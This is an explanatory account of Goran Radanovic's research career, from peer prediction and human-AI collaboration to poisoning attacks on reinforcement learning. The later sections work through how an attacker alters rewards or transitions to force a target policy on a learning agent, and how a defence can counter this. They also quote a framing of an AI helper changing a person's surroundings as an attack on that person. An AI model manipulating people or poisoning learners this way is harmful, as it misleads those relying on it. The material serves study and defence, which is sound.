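# Goran Radanovic: career and research, from EPFL to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

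## Zagreb and EPFL: rewarding honest reports that cannot be checked (2005–2017)

Goran Radanović, who signs papers as Radanovic, is a computer scientist who leads the multi-agent systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany. He studied in Zagreb from 2005 to 2010 and took a doctorate at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in 2016. He then went to Harvard University as a postdoc with David Parkes, to work on AI helpers, fairness and forecasting. MPI-SWS (2019) announced his arrival as a research group leader on 16 September 2019. Since 2022 the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the group through a grant for early-career researchers, whose aims are described in DFG's *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. On his homepage Radanović describes a general interest in systems "with intelligent and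 self-interested agents", which he studies with tools from game theory and machine learning.

### Agents, policies and equilibria

An agent is a person or program that observes, decides and acts in pursuit of a goal. One example is a driver who wants to get home from work as quickly as possible each evening. At each junction, the driver faces a state (the car's location and how heavy the traffic looks) and chooses an action, such as staying on the motorway or taking the back roads. The next state is uncertain, but some traffic conditions follow more often than others. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards (here, the negative of the minutes spent driving) make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "leave the motorway whenever it is jammed at the bridge". Reinforcement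 learning means learning a policy from rewards, either by trial and error, as the driver does by trying routes over a few weeks, or from recorded experience.

The other drivers are agents too, and each driver's travel time depends on which roads the others take. Their strategies form an equilibrium if no driver could get home sooner by switching routes while the others kept theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and a situation can have several equilibria. Both facts complicated the problem Radanovic worked on as a doctoral student.

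### From Zagreb to Lausanne

The CV in Radanovic's doctoral thesis, *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (2016), gives the dates of his education. He studied computer science at the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, taking a bachelor's degree (October 2005 to July 2008) and a master's degree with highest honours (October 2008 to July 2010). Marin Golub supervised his bachelor's and master's theses. The first was on learning classifier systems and their use on maze problems, and the second was on steganography, or hiding messages inside images, and ways of detecting it. Radanovic then spent about nine months working on mobile payment software for a company called Kron, and began a doctorate at EPFL in September 2011.

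Boi Faltings supervised him in EPFL's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Faltings had already worked for years with Radu Jurca on how to pay people for honest feedback. The thesis grew out of that work, and Jurca contributed to some of its results. In the acknowledgements, Radanovic credits Kate Larson with introducing him to multi-agent systems. He presented the thesis on 26 October 2016 to a jury that included David Parkes. The thesis extends Parkes's work with Jens Witkowski on the same problem at several points.

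A booking site wants to know whether a hotel's breakfast is good, but it won't send anyone to try it, so it asks guests. Some answer without thinking, some repeat what they expected before they arrived, and some have a stake in the answer. The site can offer money or points for a good report, but it can only check the report against those of other guests. Paying people on the basis of such comparisons is called peer prediction. The aim is a payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that if the others tell the truth, each agent does strictly best by telling the truth as well. Radanovic treats three versions of the problem, in which the collector has reports on a single task, on many similar tasks, or on a changing phenomenon where it trusts a few of the reporters.

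### One task: why a single answer is too little

The obvious rule, paying for agreement, can reward lying. Under this rule, a guest earns 1 if another guest of the same hotel, the peer, gives the same answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of guests across all hotels report "good" and 20% "bad". Someone who had a bad breakfast will think the kitchen is worse than average, and might expect a peer to say "bad" with probability 0.4, double the usual rate. But the peer is still more likely to say "good", with probability 0.6, so this guest can expect to earn more by lying. The rule rewards honesty only when guests believe that others most likely had the same experience as they did, and those with a minority experience often don't believe this.

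Radanovic proves that no cleverer rule can do better with the same single answer if the collector does not know what the agents believe. This holds even if all the agents share the same beliefs and the collector knows that they do. In the hotel example, suppose that a guest who had a good breakfast expects a peer to answer "bad" with probability 0.15. Under any payment rule that compares two reports, the extra amount a guest expects to earn by saying "bad" instead of "good" is a straight-line function of the probability that the peer says "bad". For honesty, the line has to be below zero at 0.15 (the guest with the good breakfast) and above zero at 0.4 (the guest with the bad one), so it slopes upward.

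In a town where bad breakfasts are the norm, all the proportions are reversed, so a guest who had a *good* breakfast expects a peer to say "bad" with probability 0.6. Honesty requires the line to be below zero at 0.6, but it is already positive at 0.4 and rising, so it must be positive at 0.6 too. No payment rule works in both towns, and the collector doesn't know which town it is in. The proof covers any number of possible answers, and comparing each report with several peers' reports does not help.

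One solution is to ask agents for more information, as in the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each agent gives an answer and a forecast of how others will answer, and the collector learns the agents' beliefs from the forecasts. Radanovic shows that when there are more than two possible answers, shared beliefs are not enough to make honesty an equilibrium under any rule that scores the answer and the forecast separately and adds the two scores. His own variant scores them jointly, penalising agents who give similar answers but very different forecasts. It makes honesty an equilibrium as long as agents who saw the same thing hold closer beliefs than agents who saw different things. For answers on a continuous scale, such as a pollution reading, he proves that the agents must share the same set of beliefs.

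This is a real advance in theory, but it requires every hotel guest to provide a probability forecast, which is a lot to ask of someone writing a review. The one-task chapter also does not address collusion. Honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, but not necessarily the highest-paying one.

### Many tasks: the peer truth serum

But a booking site has thousands of hotels, and reports about the other hotels show how common each answer is. The collector can use them to find out which town it is in without asking anyone for a forecast.

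Jurca and Faltings had earlier proposed a peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on a rare answer than on a common one, but the collector had to know the frequencies of the answers in advance. The robust peer truth serum in the thesis estimates them from the reports. To pay a guest, the collector draws one report from each of several tasks, including the peer's report on the guest's hotel, and calculates the share *f* of the sample that matches the guest's answer. The guest earns 1/*f* − 1 if the peer's answer matches and −1 if it doesn't, except that the payment is 0 if nobody in the sample gave the guest's answer.

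For the guest with the bad breakfast, agreement on "bad" is worth 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and agreement on "good" only 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25:

| Guest's report | Peer agrees | Peer disagrees | Average pay | Average if agreement alone pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (the truth) | 4, with probability 0.4 | −1, with probability 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| "Good" (a lie) | 0.25, with probability 0.6 | −1, with probability 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.6 |

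The guest who enjoyed breakfast also earns more by telling the truth, though the margin is smaller, with an expected payment of about 0.06 for "good" and −0.25 for "bad". These averages assume a large sample. A sample of only ten tasks sometimes lacks the rare answer, and the expected payment for a truthful "bad" then drops from 1 to about 0.87.

The scheme requires agents' beliefs to meet what Radanovic calls the self-predicting condition. When an agent sees an answer, the probability it gives to a peer having that answer must rise by a larger *factor* than the probability of any other answer. The disappointed guest's beliefs meet this condition, since "bad" doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while "good" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Unlike simple agreement, the condition does not require "bad" to become the more likely answer.

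The condition fails if somebody believes that other people systematically mean the reverse by the same words. Radanovic proves that if such beliefs are allowed, no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for everyone. A milder problem arises with neighbouring answers such as "good" and "very good", where seeing one makes the other more likely too. The scheme still works if there are enough tasks. When the rarest answer has a 5% share and the sample covers ten tasks, the guarantee holds only if the proportional rise of a neighbouring answer is at most 19% of the rise of the answer seen. With a hundred tasks, the limit is 96%.

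### Could everyone just give the same answer?

The natural objection to any scheme that pays for matching is that guests could all write "good" without tasting anything. They would match every time, and under simple agreement they would earn the maximum. Under the robust serum they earn nothing, because if everybody says "good", *f* is 1 and each match pays 1/1 − 1 = 0. Answering at random also earns about zero on average. Honest guests in the example earn 0.25 on average, so they would earn less by colluding blindly, even ignoring the effort of organising it.

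A simulation with air-pollution data from Strasbourg shows why estimating *f* from live reports matters. Radanovic took four weeks of hourly nitrogen dioxide levels at 116 locations, sorted them into four grades from low to extra-high, and computed what sensors would earn under different strategies. With the older serum and its fixed frequencies, honest sensors earned 1.99 per report on average, while sensors that all reported "extra-high", the rarest grade, earned 17.62. With the robust serum, honest sensors averaged 0.68 and those that all reported "extra-high" earned 0. Sensors that colluded partially, by merging the four grades into two, earned 0.23.

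Radanovic proves that, under the self-predicting condition and with enough tasks, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting. Agents who consistently swapped the words "good" and "bad" would earn the same as honest ones, but this is not much of a worry because they would still have to evaluate what they rate and would also have to coordinate on the swap.

The proof assumes that agents can tell tasks apart only by what they observe, but real hotels have names. If guests agreed to write "good" about every hotel in the first half of the alphabet and "bad" about the rest, they would match every time with *f* at about one half, and earn 1 per report, four times the honest average. In the thesis, Radanovic acknowledges this type of collusion, which other researchers had pointed out, and leaves it for future work. He doubts that people would do it in practice. That may be right for casual reviewers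 who never meet, but it is less convincing where the same people report often and can talk to each other.

### The peer-grading experiment

Radanovic tried the scheme on students in EPFL's "Artificial Intelligence" course, which had three quizzes over the semester. In each quiz, students added missing code to one program and looked for mistakes in another. Afterwards, they received the correct solutions and could volunteer to grade anonymous parts of their classmates' work for bonus points. The teaching assistants graded the same quizzes officially, which provided a standard to compare the students' grading against.

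He divided the students into three groups and rotated three reward schemes among them: a constant bonus for taking part, a bonus for agreeing with a peer, and a simplified robust peer truth serum, rescaled so that nobody could lose points. Before each round, a short tutorial with a test question explained the scheme. The schemes did not differ significantly over the first two quizzes, in which every volunteer graded four partial solutions. He raised the number to ten for the third quiz.

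| Scheme (third quiz) | Students | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robust peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Agreement with a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Constant bonus | 14 | 11.98% |

The serum's advantage over agreement was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0255), and its advantage over the constant bonus was barely so (p = 0.0497). Agreement and the constant bonus did not differ significantly (p = 0.5566).

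This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes from 46 students on one quiz out of three, and the design had been changed after two null results. A standard correction for three comparisons would put the significance threshold near 0.017, and neither result would meet it. In the third quiz, each scheme was also used with one fixed group of students, so a group that happened to contain more careful graders would produce the same results. The experiment does show that students can work under such a scheme after a brief tutorial, but finding out whether it makes them grade better would need a larger trial.

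### When some reporters want the answer to be wrong

No bonus will persuade a factory owner to report honestly if they installed pollution sensors to hide the factory's emissions. For this case, the thesis drops the assumption that everybody responds to payment and adds a few trusted sensors that report accurately but rarely. Between those trusted reports, the collector has to keep a public estimate up to date using reports whose accuracy it can't yet judge.

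Reputation systems commonly handle this by accepting reports only from sources whose reputation is above a threshold. An attacker can exploit this by reporting honestly while below the threshold, when the reports are ignored, and lying once above it. The system then uses only the false reports, and the damage grows without limit.

Radanovic's alternative, the stochastic influence limiter, adapts an earlier algorithm by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami whose computing time rises steeply with the number of reporters. Instead of using a threshold, it includes a report in the estimate with probability *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the source's reputation, so a newcomer who starts at 0.1 has a chance of about 9%. When the next trusted reading arrives, the collector gives each report a score *s* between −1 and 1, based on how much it improved or worsened the estimate, or would have done if accepted. The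 collector then multiplies the source's reputation by 1 + η*s*, where η is a learning rate of at most one half. As a result, the reputation of a good source grows exponentially, and a liar loses more reputation the more harm its reports do.

The proof that this harm is bounded starts from the expected effect of one report, which is *s* · *r*/(*r* + 1). The update rule implies that the logarithm of (*r* + 1) changes in each round by at most η times this effect. Reputation stays positive, so the logarithm does too, and the sum of all the effects can never fall below −*r*₀/η, where *r*₀ is the starting reputation. With *r*₀ = 0.1 and η = ½, this lower bound is −0.2. An attacker's total expected damage is therefore less than a fifth of what a single worst-case report could do if accepted, however long the attacker stays and whatever pattern of truth and lies it follows.

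In a simulation on the Strasbourg data, 30 of 40 mobile sensors were malicious. A standard threshold system handled sensors that built up trust and then lied consistently. Against three more devious strategies, its average loss stayed well above zero, and against two of those it kept rising. The influence limiter's average loss approached zero in all four cases.

Because the collector is cautious, it also discards good reports from honest newcomers. Radanovic proves that this loss is bounded too, but in the simulation the bound was about 104 score units for the ten honest sensors, compared with a bound of 6 on the direct damage by all thirty attackers. The guarantee covers only the direct effect of each report, and it applies to each account separately, so an attacker who can open accounts freely can do the same limited damage again with each new one. It also depends on the trusted sensors.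 Radanovic names replacing them with peer comparison as the next step, and warns that the presence of liars could undermine the beliefs on which the peer truth serum depends.

### The book with Faltings

In the summer of 2016, shortly before he finished his thesis, Radanovic was due to present a tutorial called "Eliciting High-Quality Information" at two large AI conferences, IJCAI and ECAI. His collaboration with Faltings continued into 2017, according to the publication list at MPI-SWS, with an article for German-speaking computer scientists in *Informatik-Spektrum*, another paper with Jurca on the peer truth serum, and a book, *Game Theory for Data Science: Eliciting Truthful Information* (Morgan & Claypool).

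## Harvard: AI helpers, fairness and forecasting (to 2019)

Radanovic arrived at Harvard between October 2016, when he presented his thesis, and December 2017, when a conference paper listed him there. He joined the EconCS group, which works on problems that economics and computer science share. David Parkes founded the group and has been on the Harvard faculty since 2001, according to the profile *David Parkes, Ph.D*. His CV (2025) lists a doctoral thesis on auctions, a visiting professorship at EPFL in 2008–09 and, since October 2023, the deanship of Harvard's engineering school.

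In Radanovic's doctoral work, agents might lie because they had different goals from the person collecting their reports. His first Harvard project on AI helpers studied two agents who share a goal but still hinder each other because they disagree about what their actions will do.

### A helper that knows better

Christos Dimitrakakis and Parkes had started on this problem without Radanovic, in a paper with Firas Jarboui and Lior Seeman. Radanovic joined them for the next version, *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017), which considers a car that can drive itself but lets the driver take over. A driver who overestimates the risk of rare accidents may take over when they shouldn't.

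A multi-view decision process is a Markov decision process for two agents, an AI helper and a person, who share a reward function but each have their own transition probabilities. The helper has the correct probabilities and also knows the person's, which may be wrong. The helper commits to a policy first, and the person responds with the policy that looks best under their own probabilities.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a helper opens one of two gates, L or R, and the person then goes through or waits. The person misjudges only the value of going through L.

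| Gate | True value of going | Value of waiting | What the person thinks going is worth | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 4 | 2 | Waits |
| R | 7 | 3 | 7 | Goes |

A helper that assumes the person shares its beliefs opens L, expecting 10, and the pair get 4. A helper that accounts for the person's mistake opens R, and they get 7. But a helper that made the same mistake as the person would also open R, because it would expect at most 4 behind L. Correcting that helper's beliefs without telling it that the person is still mistaken would therefore lower the joint result from 7 to 4.

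Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that part of this ordering always holds. A helper that knows the person's beliefs does at least as well as one that assumes agreement, though it may fall short of what two well-informed agents could achieve (10 in the example). They also prove a loose bound on the loss from assuming agreement, 2*d*/(1 − γ)², where *d* is the largest total gap between the two agents' predictions of the next state and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward with each step of delay. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the total reward cannot exceed 20, while the bound is 800*d*. The bound is therefore informative only if *d* is below 0.025, which means the two agents hardly disagree.

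The algorithm works backwards from the final step to find a good policy for the helper. In each state, it considers each action the person could take and finds the best mix of helper actions that would lead the person to choose it. It uses the true probabilities to judge which mix is best and the person's probabilities to predict how the person will respond. It then keeps the best result and moves back a step. The solution is only approximate, because the person's current choice depends on what the helper has committed to do later, and the best policy can depend on the whole history. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

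The team tested the algorithm in two simulations in which the person could override the helper but incurred a penalty for doing so. In one, a driver on a motorway overestimated the risk of accidents, by a factor of 25 in some of the runs, and wanted to stay in a slower lane than was best. In the other, the pair had to collect food and maintain a shelter on a five-by-five grid. In both, helpers that took the person's errors into account did considerably better than the naive helper. When the penalty was small, the naive helper did worse even than a helper with the person's mistaken beliefs. The person's choices prevailed with either helper, but with the naive one they repeatedly incurred the penalty for overriding it. The simulated loss therefore came from these penalties and might not appear in a system without them.

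In MPI-SWS's *Research Spotlight* (2020), Radanovic's group concludes that making one agent more accurate "can degrade the joint performance" unless that agent allows for the other's imperfections. The simulations suggest this can happen, but they involve no real people, and the helper is told exactly what the simulated person believes, which a real helper would have to infer. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) addresses this problem, also in simulation, and reports that an assistant does better when it infers a person's biases and allows for them. Radanovic himself returned to helpers in a 2021 paper with Parkes and Paul Tylkin, another of the 2017 authors, using two-player Atari games.

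### A partner who keeps changing

People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. A driver may grab the wheel constantly in the first week with an autopilot and hardly ever by the third month. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the helper knows how its partner thinks in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*. His co-authors Rati Devidze and Adish Singla were at MPI-SWS, which Radanovic was about to join.

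The two agents repeat a task over *T* episodes and share the reward. At the start of each episode, the helper commits to a policy without knowing its partner's, and at the end it sees the policy the partner used. The aim is to keep the helper's regret low, where regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of partner policies and what the helper earned. If total regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

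As the partner changes, the rewards and transitions change too, and old experience becomes misleading. The helper learns only from the last Γ episodes. It works out one policy from the last episode, another from the last two, and so on up to Γ, then averages them. Recent episodes count more because they appear in more of these calculations. Averaging also prevents sudden changes in the helper's own policy, which might upset a human partner.

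How long should the window be? If ρ is the most that the partner's policy changes from one episode to the next, the regret is at most of the order of

*T*·Γ^(−3/4) + ρ·*T*·Γ.

The first term is the regret from learning from too few episodes, and the second is the regret from relying on outdated ones. If ρ shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−α), the partner changes less at each step in a longer collaboration. The two terms then balance when Γ is about *T*^(4α/7), and the regret is of the order of *T*^(1−3α/7). If the partner changes very slowly (α of 7/4 or more), the regret is of the order of *T*^(1/4).

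The guarantee depends heavily on α. With α = 1, making the collaboration a hundred times longer reduces the bound on average regret to about a seventh. With α = 0.1, it reduces the bound by only 18%. With α = 0, the partner can keep making changes of the same size however long the collaboration lasts, and there is no guarantee.

Radanovic and colleagues show that a better algorithm is unlikely to fix this. They prove that any efficient algorithm with low regret at α = 0 would also give an efficient solution to a hard version of the parity problem. In that problem, a learner sees strings of zeros and ones, each labeled according to whether some hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the learner has to predict the labels anyway. Computer scientists widely believe that even an easier version has no efficient solution. The result depends on that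 belief and concerns a worst case in which the partner has as much influence as possible over what happens next, but it explains why the researchers need some limit on the partner's changes.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a good joint result, since the partner could be playing badly throughout. To get such a guarantee, the paper uses a condition from game theory called smoothness. Roughly, if the helper follows its half of the best joint plan, the pair must still earn at least λ times the optimum, minus μ times what they actually earn, whatever the partner does. A helper with vanishing regret does at least as well on average as it would by sticking to that half of the plan. So if the pair's actual average is *V*, then *V* ≥ λ·optimum − μ·*V*, which means *V* is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. With λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2, for example, the pair get at least two thirds of the best possible result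 in the long run. If a single mistake by the partner ruins the result, λ will be close to zero and the guarantee is weak.

This is a theoretical result with strong assumptions. The helper knows the MDP and sees its partner's complete policy after every episode, whereas a real car would see only the driver's actions. The bound also grows with roughly the sixth power of the time the environment takes to stop depending on its starting state, so doubling that time multiplies the bound by about 64. The theory is a much better fit for a driver who gradually comes to trust an autopilot than for one who suddenly stops trusting it after a near miss.

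### Which loan decision seems fair?

Unlike AI helpers and their partners, fairness researchers often disagree about what counts as a good result. In 2016, ProPublica journalists argued that COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants because its false alarm rates differed by race. The company behind COMPAS replied that the program's predictions were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Researchers have since proved that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

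Radanovic and Parkes co-wrote *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which asked the public about three definitions of fairness. The first requires similar treatment for similar people. The second, the meritocratic definition, forbids favouring a worse candidate over a better one. The third, calibrated fairness, requires treatment in proportion to merit. Radanovic, Parkes and Yang Liu had helped to propose it in 2017.

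Participants read about two people who had each applied for a $50,000 loan from a loan officer with only $50,000 to lend. They rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair): giving everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, splitting the money equally, or splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates. The first study had 200 participants and did not mention race. The second had 1,800 and described one applicant as white and the other as Black. All participants were US residents, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid 20 cents each.

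The table gives the statistically significant preferences.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Race not shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 / $23,810 | Proportional over equal; both over all-to-one | Proportional and equal over all-to-one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 / $18,182 | Proportional over both others | Proportional over both others; equal over all-to-one if the better applicant was white |
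| 90% and 10% | $45,000 / $5,000 | Proportional and all-to-one over equal | Proportional over both others; all-to-one over equal if the better applicant was Black |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 / $8,333 | Proportional over equal | Proportional over both others; all-to-one over equal if the better applicant was Black |

The proportional split was clearly popular, and Saxena and colleagues take this as support for calibrated fairness. That support is weaker than it looks, because someone who believes in the meritocratic definition, which permits all three decisions, could still like the proportional split best. The split is also a natural compromise between the other two options.

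The survey also used a simplified version of calibrated fairness, which the researchers say in a footnote was meant to be more intuitive. The formal version would divide the money in proportion to how often each applicant repays when the other doesn't. If the two repayments are independent, the better applicant would get about $38,900 in the 70/40 case, instead of $31,800. In the 100/20 case, the better applicant always repays, so they would get the full $50,000. The researchers treated this all-to-one decision as a violation of calibrated fairness, and participants in the larger study rated it less fair than the proportional split. People seem to like proportional division, which is not quite the definition the researchers had proposed.

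The authors also see some support for affirmative action in the results on race. Participants favoured giving everything to a much stronger applicant over an equal split only when that applicant was Black. But a difference that is significant in one group and not in another is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two. The samples were also mostly white (82% and 74%), and about nine in ten participants had attended college.

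### Peer prediction for forecasters

The last of these projects returned to peer prediction, the subject of Radanovic's thesis. Forecasters usually earn a score only once the outcome is known, which gives them little reason to keep updating their forecasts. Peer prediction could give them daily feedback before then. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes tested this in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (2020). All three were at Harvard when they did the work, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it. Debmalya Mandal later became one of Radanovic's most frequent co-authors.

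In October 2018, 891 Mechanical Turk workers spent seven days forecasting 18 events in sport, politics, the economy and entertainment, such as whether Bitcoin would rise above $6,500 on the final Saturday. The standard payment was based on the Brier score, which gives a forecast of probability *f* a score of 1 − (1 − *f*)² if the event happens and 1 − *f*² if it doesn't. The daily peer score rewarded agreement with others on the same question and subtracted agreement across different questions, so that workers would not gain by giving the same answer to every question. All four payment schemes had the same expected payment.

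| Scheme | Workers | Average individual score | Score of best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier payment at the end | 207 | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Daily peer payment | 220 | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Brier payment, plus daily peer ranking without money | 238 | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Brier payment, plus daily peer payment | 226 | 0.717 | 0.851 |

The last column shows combined forecasts from the 75 workers in each group who updated most, with more weight given to frequent updaters and the result pushed away from 50%. Neither column shows a significant difference in average accuracy across all questions.

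Daily peer payments made workers return more often, update more and change their forecasts by larger amounts than workers who were paid only at the end. But the payments did not improve the forecasts. On easy questions and those with a steady flow of news, the two schemes with daily payments did significantly worse under some ways of combining forecasts. Mandal and colleagues suspect that the money encouraged pointless updates on easy questions.

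They recommend the daily ranking without money, arguing that it increases engagement and should therefore help more over longer periods. The evidence for this is weak. Across all workers, those who saw rankings came back significantly less often than those with the end payment alone. Among only the 75 most active workers in each group, the ranking led to more updates than the end payment. But those 75 were the top 32% of the ranking group and the top 36% of the end-payment group, so the comparison would slightly favour the ranking even if it had no effect.

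*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is harsher. It objects, fairly, that a one-week study is not about long-term forecasting. It also says the workers "possessed no foresight" because their average error was worse than a random guesser's. They did score below 0.75, which anyone can get by always answering 50%, but even a simple average of their forecasts scored between 0.79 and 0.81, so the group as a whole knew something. The review also objects that the study compared workers with participants in an earlier forecasting tournament and not with each other. That appears to be a misreading, since Mandal and colleagues describe pairing each response with those of 100 other users and using the tournament data to calibrate the scores.

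Peer prediction may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for motivating them. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used peer prediction scores to decide whose forecasts should count most when no forecaster has a track record. Across 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting combined forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from a range of existing methods.

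## Founding a group at MPI-SWS: poisoned rewards and shared responsibility (from 2019)

When Radanovic joined MPI-SWS in 2019, his stated interests included "value-aligned artificial intelligence", human-AI collaboration and decision-making systems that consider society's interests, according to MPI-SWS's *New faculty* (2025). Within a year, attacks on AI systems, which he had not listed, had become one of his main subjects.

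Adish Singla joined the institute's faculty in October 2017, after a doctorate at ETH Zurich and more than three years as a development lead at the search engine Bing. He heads a group on machine teaching, the study of how to design examples or environments so that a learner picks up a given behaviour. According to the publication list at MPI-SWS, he has co-authored 21 of Radanovic's works, more than any other co-author.

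The group's DFG grant, which MPI-SWS's *News 2022* (2022) announced in January 2022, comes from the Emmy Noether Programme and runs for six years. The project's subtitle is *Foundations of Robust and Accountable Decision Making*. DFG defines robustness as the ability to deal with adversaries and uncertainty, and accountability as the ability to account for one's behaviour. The project pursues both, in the agents themselves and in the systems around them:

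| | Robustness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Cope with other agents, including hostile ones | Explain their actions |
| Systems | Pass trusted information to learners | Assign responsibility for outcomes |

The group had already published on both by the time the grant began.

### From steering a partner to attacking one

The work on attacks grew out of the work on helpers. In the two Harvard models of collaboration, a helper influences its partner only by acting alongside them. The group's research spotlight in MPI-SWS's *News 2020* (2020) adds a more direct method, changing the partner's surroundings. The helper could make some actions require more effort from the person, or change what the person's actions seem to achieve. The spotlight describes this as "nothing else but a form of an adversarial attack" by the AI on the human.

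Teaching with rewards and attacking with them involve the same mathematics. A teacher who awards points for showing your working and a fraudster who tampers with the profit figures a trading program learns from both want to know which rewards will produce a certain behaviour. This is why the group's first paper on attacks has "policy teaching" in its title.

### How to poison an environment

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues consider an attacker who wants an agent to adopt a target policy. The attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, but not how the agent learns. The attacker must make the target policy better than every other policy by some margin, while changing the environment as little as possible.

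Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, A and B, with true rewards of 1 and 0.6. An attacker wants B to look better than A by 0.1. Lowering A's reward to 0.5 would do it, but an attacker who wants to minimize the sum of the squared changes would lower A's reward to 0.75 and raise B's to 0.85. The sum is then 0.125 instead of 0.25.

The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An agent with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the 100 that differ from the target in a single state. They computed the best reward attack for an environment of this size in less than a second.

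How much the attacker has to change the rewards depends on how bad the target policy is to begin with. For each action outside the target policy, we can calculate how much average reward the agent would gain by switching to that action in that one state, add the margin, and divide by the share of time the agent would then spend in the state. (If the agent is rarely there, a small change to the reward hardly affects its average.) The largest of these numbers, *m*, is an upper limit on how much the attacker has to change any single reward. The lower limit is *m*·α/2, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independent the next state is of the current state and action. In the example, *m* is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and α is 1, so the limits are 0.25 and 0.5, and the attack above achieves the lower one.

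Poisoning rewards always works in this setting, but poisoning transitions may not. If every state gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the agent ends up. Otherwise, the attacker can make unwanted actions lead more often to the state that is worst for an agent following the target policy. In a simulated chain of four states, no transition attack could achieve a margin above 0.85, while reward attacks could, with larger changes to the rewards. Transitions are sometimes easier to tamper with, though, as in stock control, where they depend on supply and demand.

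When an agent learns as it goes, the attacker has to keep altering the rewards it sees. Showing B as 0.85 means altering the reward every time the agent plays B, which the attacker wants it to do for ever. It is better to leave B alone and lower A to 0.5. This change is larger, but the attacker makes it only when the agent tries A, which a competent learner does less and less. Better learners therefore take less tampering to mislead. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than time, both the average change to the rewards and the share of unwanted actions shrink towards zero.

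Their conclusion that an attacker can "easily succeed" applies to an attacker who knows the environment completely and can alter it at will. Researchers are still studying the limits of such attacks in other settings. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), which cites two later papers from Radanovic's group, deals with linear MDPs, in which a set of features describes the rewards and transitions.

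### A defence against an economical attacker

An agent that maximizes the poisoned rewards in the example plays B and gets 0.6. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, show how it can do better when the attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary. The agent can use the fact that such an attack puts the target policy ahead of its closest rivals by exactly the margin.

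Suppose the agent sees 0.75 and 0.85 and knows that an attacker would have aimed for a margin of 0.1. It can then work out that the true rewards are 0.75 + *x* for A and 0.85 − *x* for B, where *x* is zero or more. If it plays A with probability *p*, it can expect

0.85 − 0.1*p* + *x*(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is below one half, a large enough *x* makes the agent's reward arbitrarily low. If *p* is one half or more, the worst case is *x* = 0, and the agent gets 0.85 − 0.1*p*. The best guarantee is therefore at *p* = ½, where the agent tosses a fair coin and gets 0.8 whatever *x* is, recovering half of the reward it lost to the attack.

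Banihashem and colleagues extend this to many states, where a standard optimisation program finds the policy with the best worst case. They prove that the agent's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a simulated four-state chain, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03.

Planning for the worst case can reduce the reward an agent actually earns. In the example, always playing A would guarantee 0.75 and actually earn 1, while the coin-tossing agent guarantees 0.05 more but earns 0.2 less. With many actions the choice is harder, because several may be tied for second place and the agent can't tell which of them the attacker demoted. Banihashem and colleagues prove that in such cases no defence can reliably avoid much more than half of the loss. They also show that when actions strongly affect which states come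 next, the defended agent can sometimes do worse than one that trusts the rewards it sees.

The agent needs to know only an upper limit on the attacker's margin, not the exact figure. If the rewards are poisoned, a limit that is too high does no harm. But if nobody has tampered with them and B is in fact better, the agent tosses its coin unnecessarily and gets 0.8 instead of 0.85. If the limit is too low, the defence has no effect and the agent gets 0.6.

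An attacker who knows this can aim for a larger margin. Showing 0.65 and 0.95 would defeat an agent that expects margins of at most 0.2, though the attacker would have to move each reward by 0.35 instead of 0.25. Banihashem and colleagues leave this contest between attacker and agent for future work. Adding random noise to the poisoned rewards also weakens their defence, because the agent can no longer see which actions are exactly one margin behind. The method is therefore much stronger against an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible and adds no noise.

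### Training an agent against its attackers

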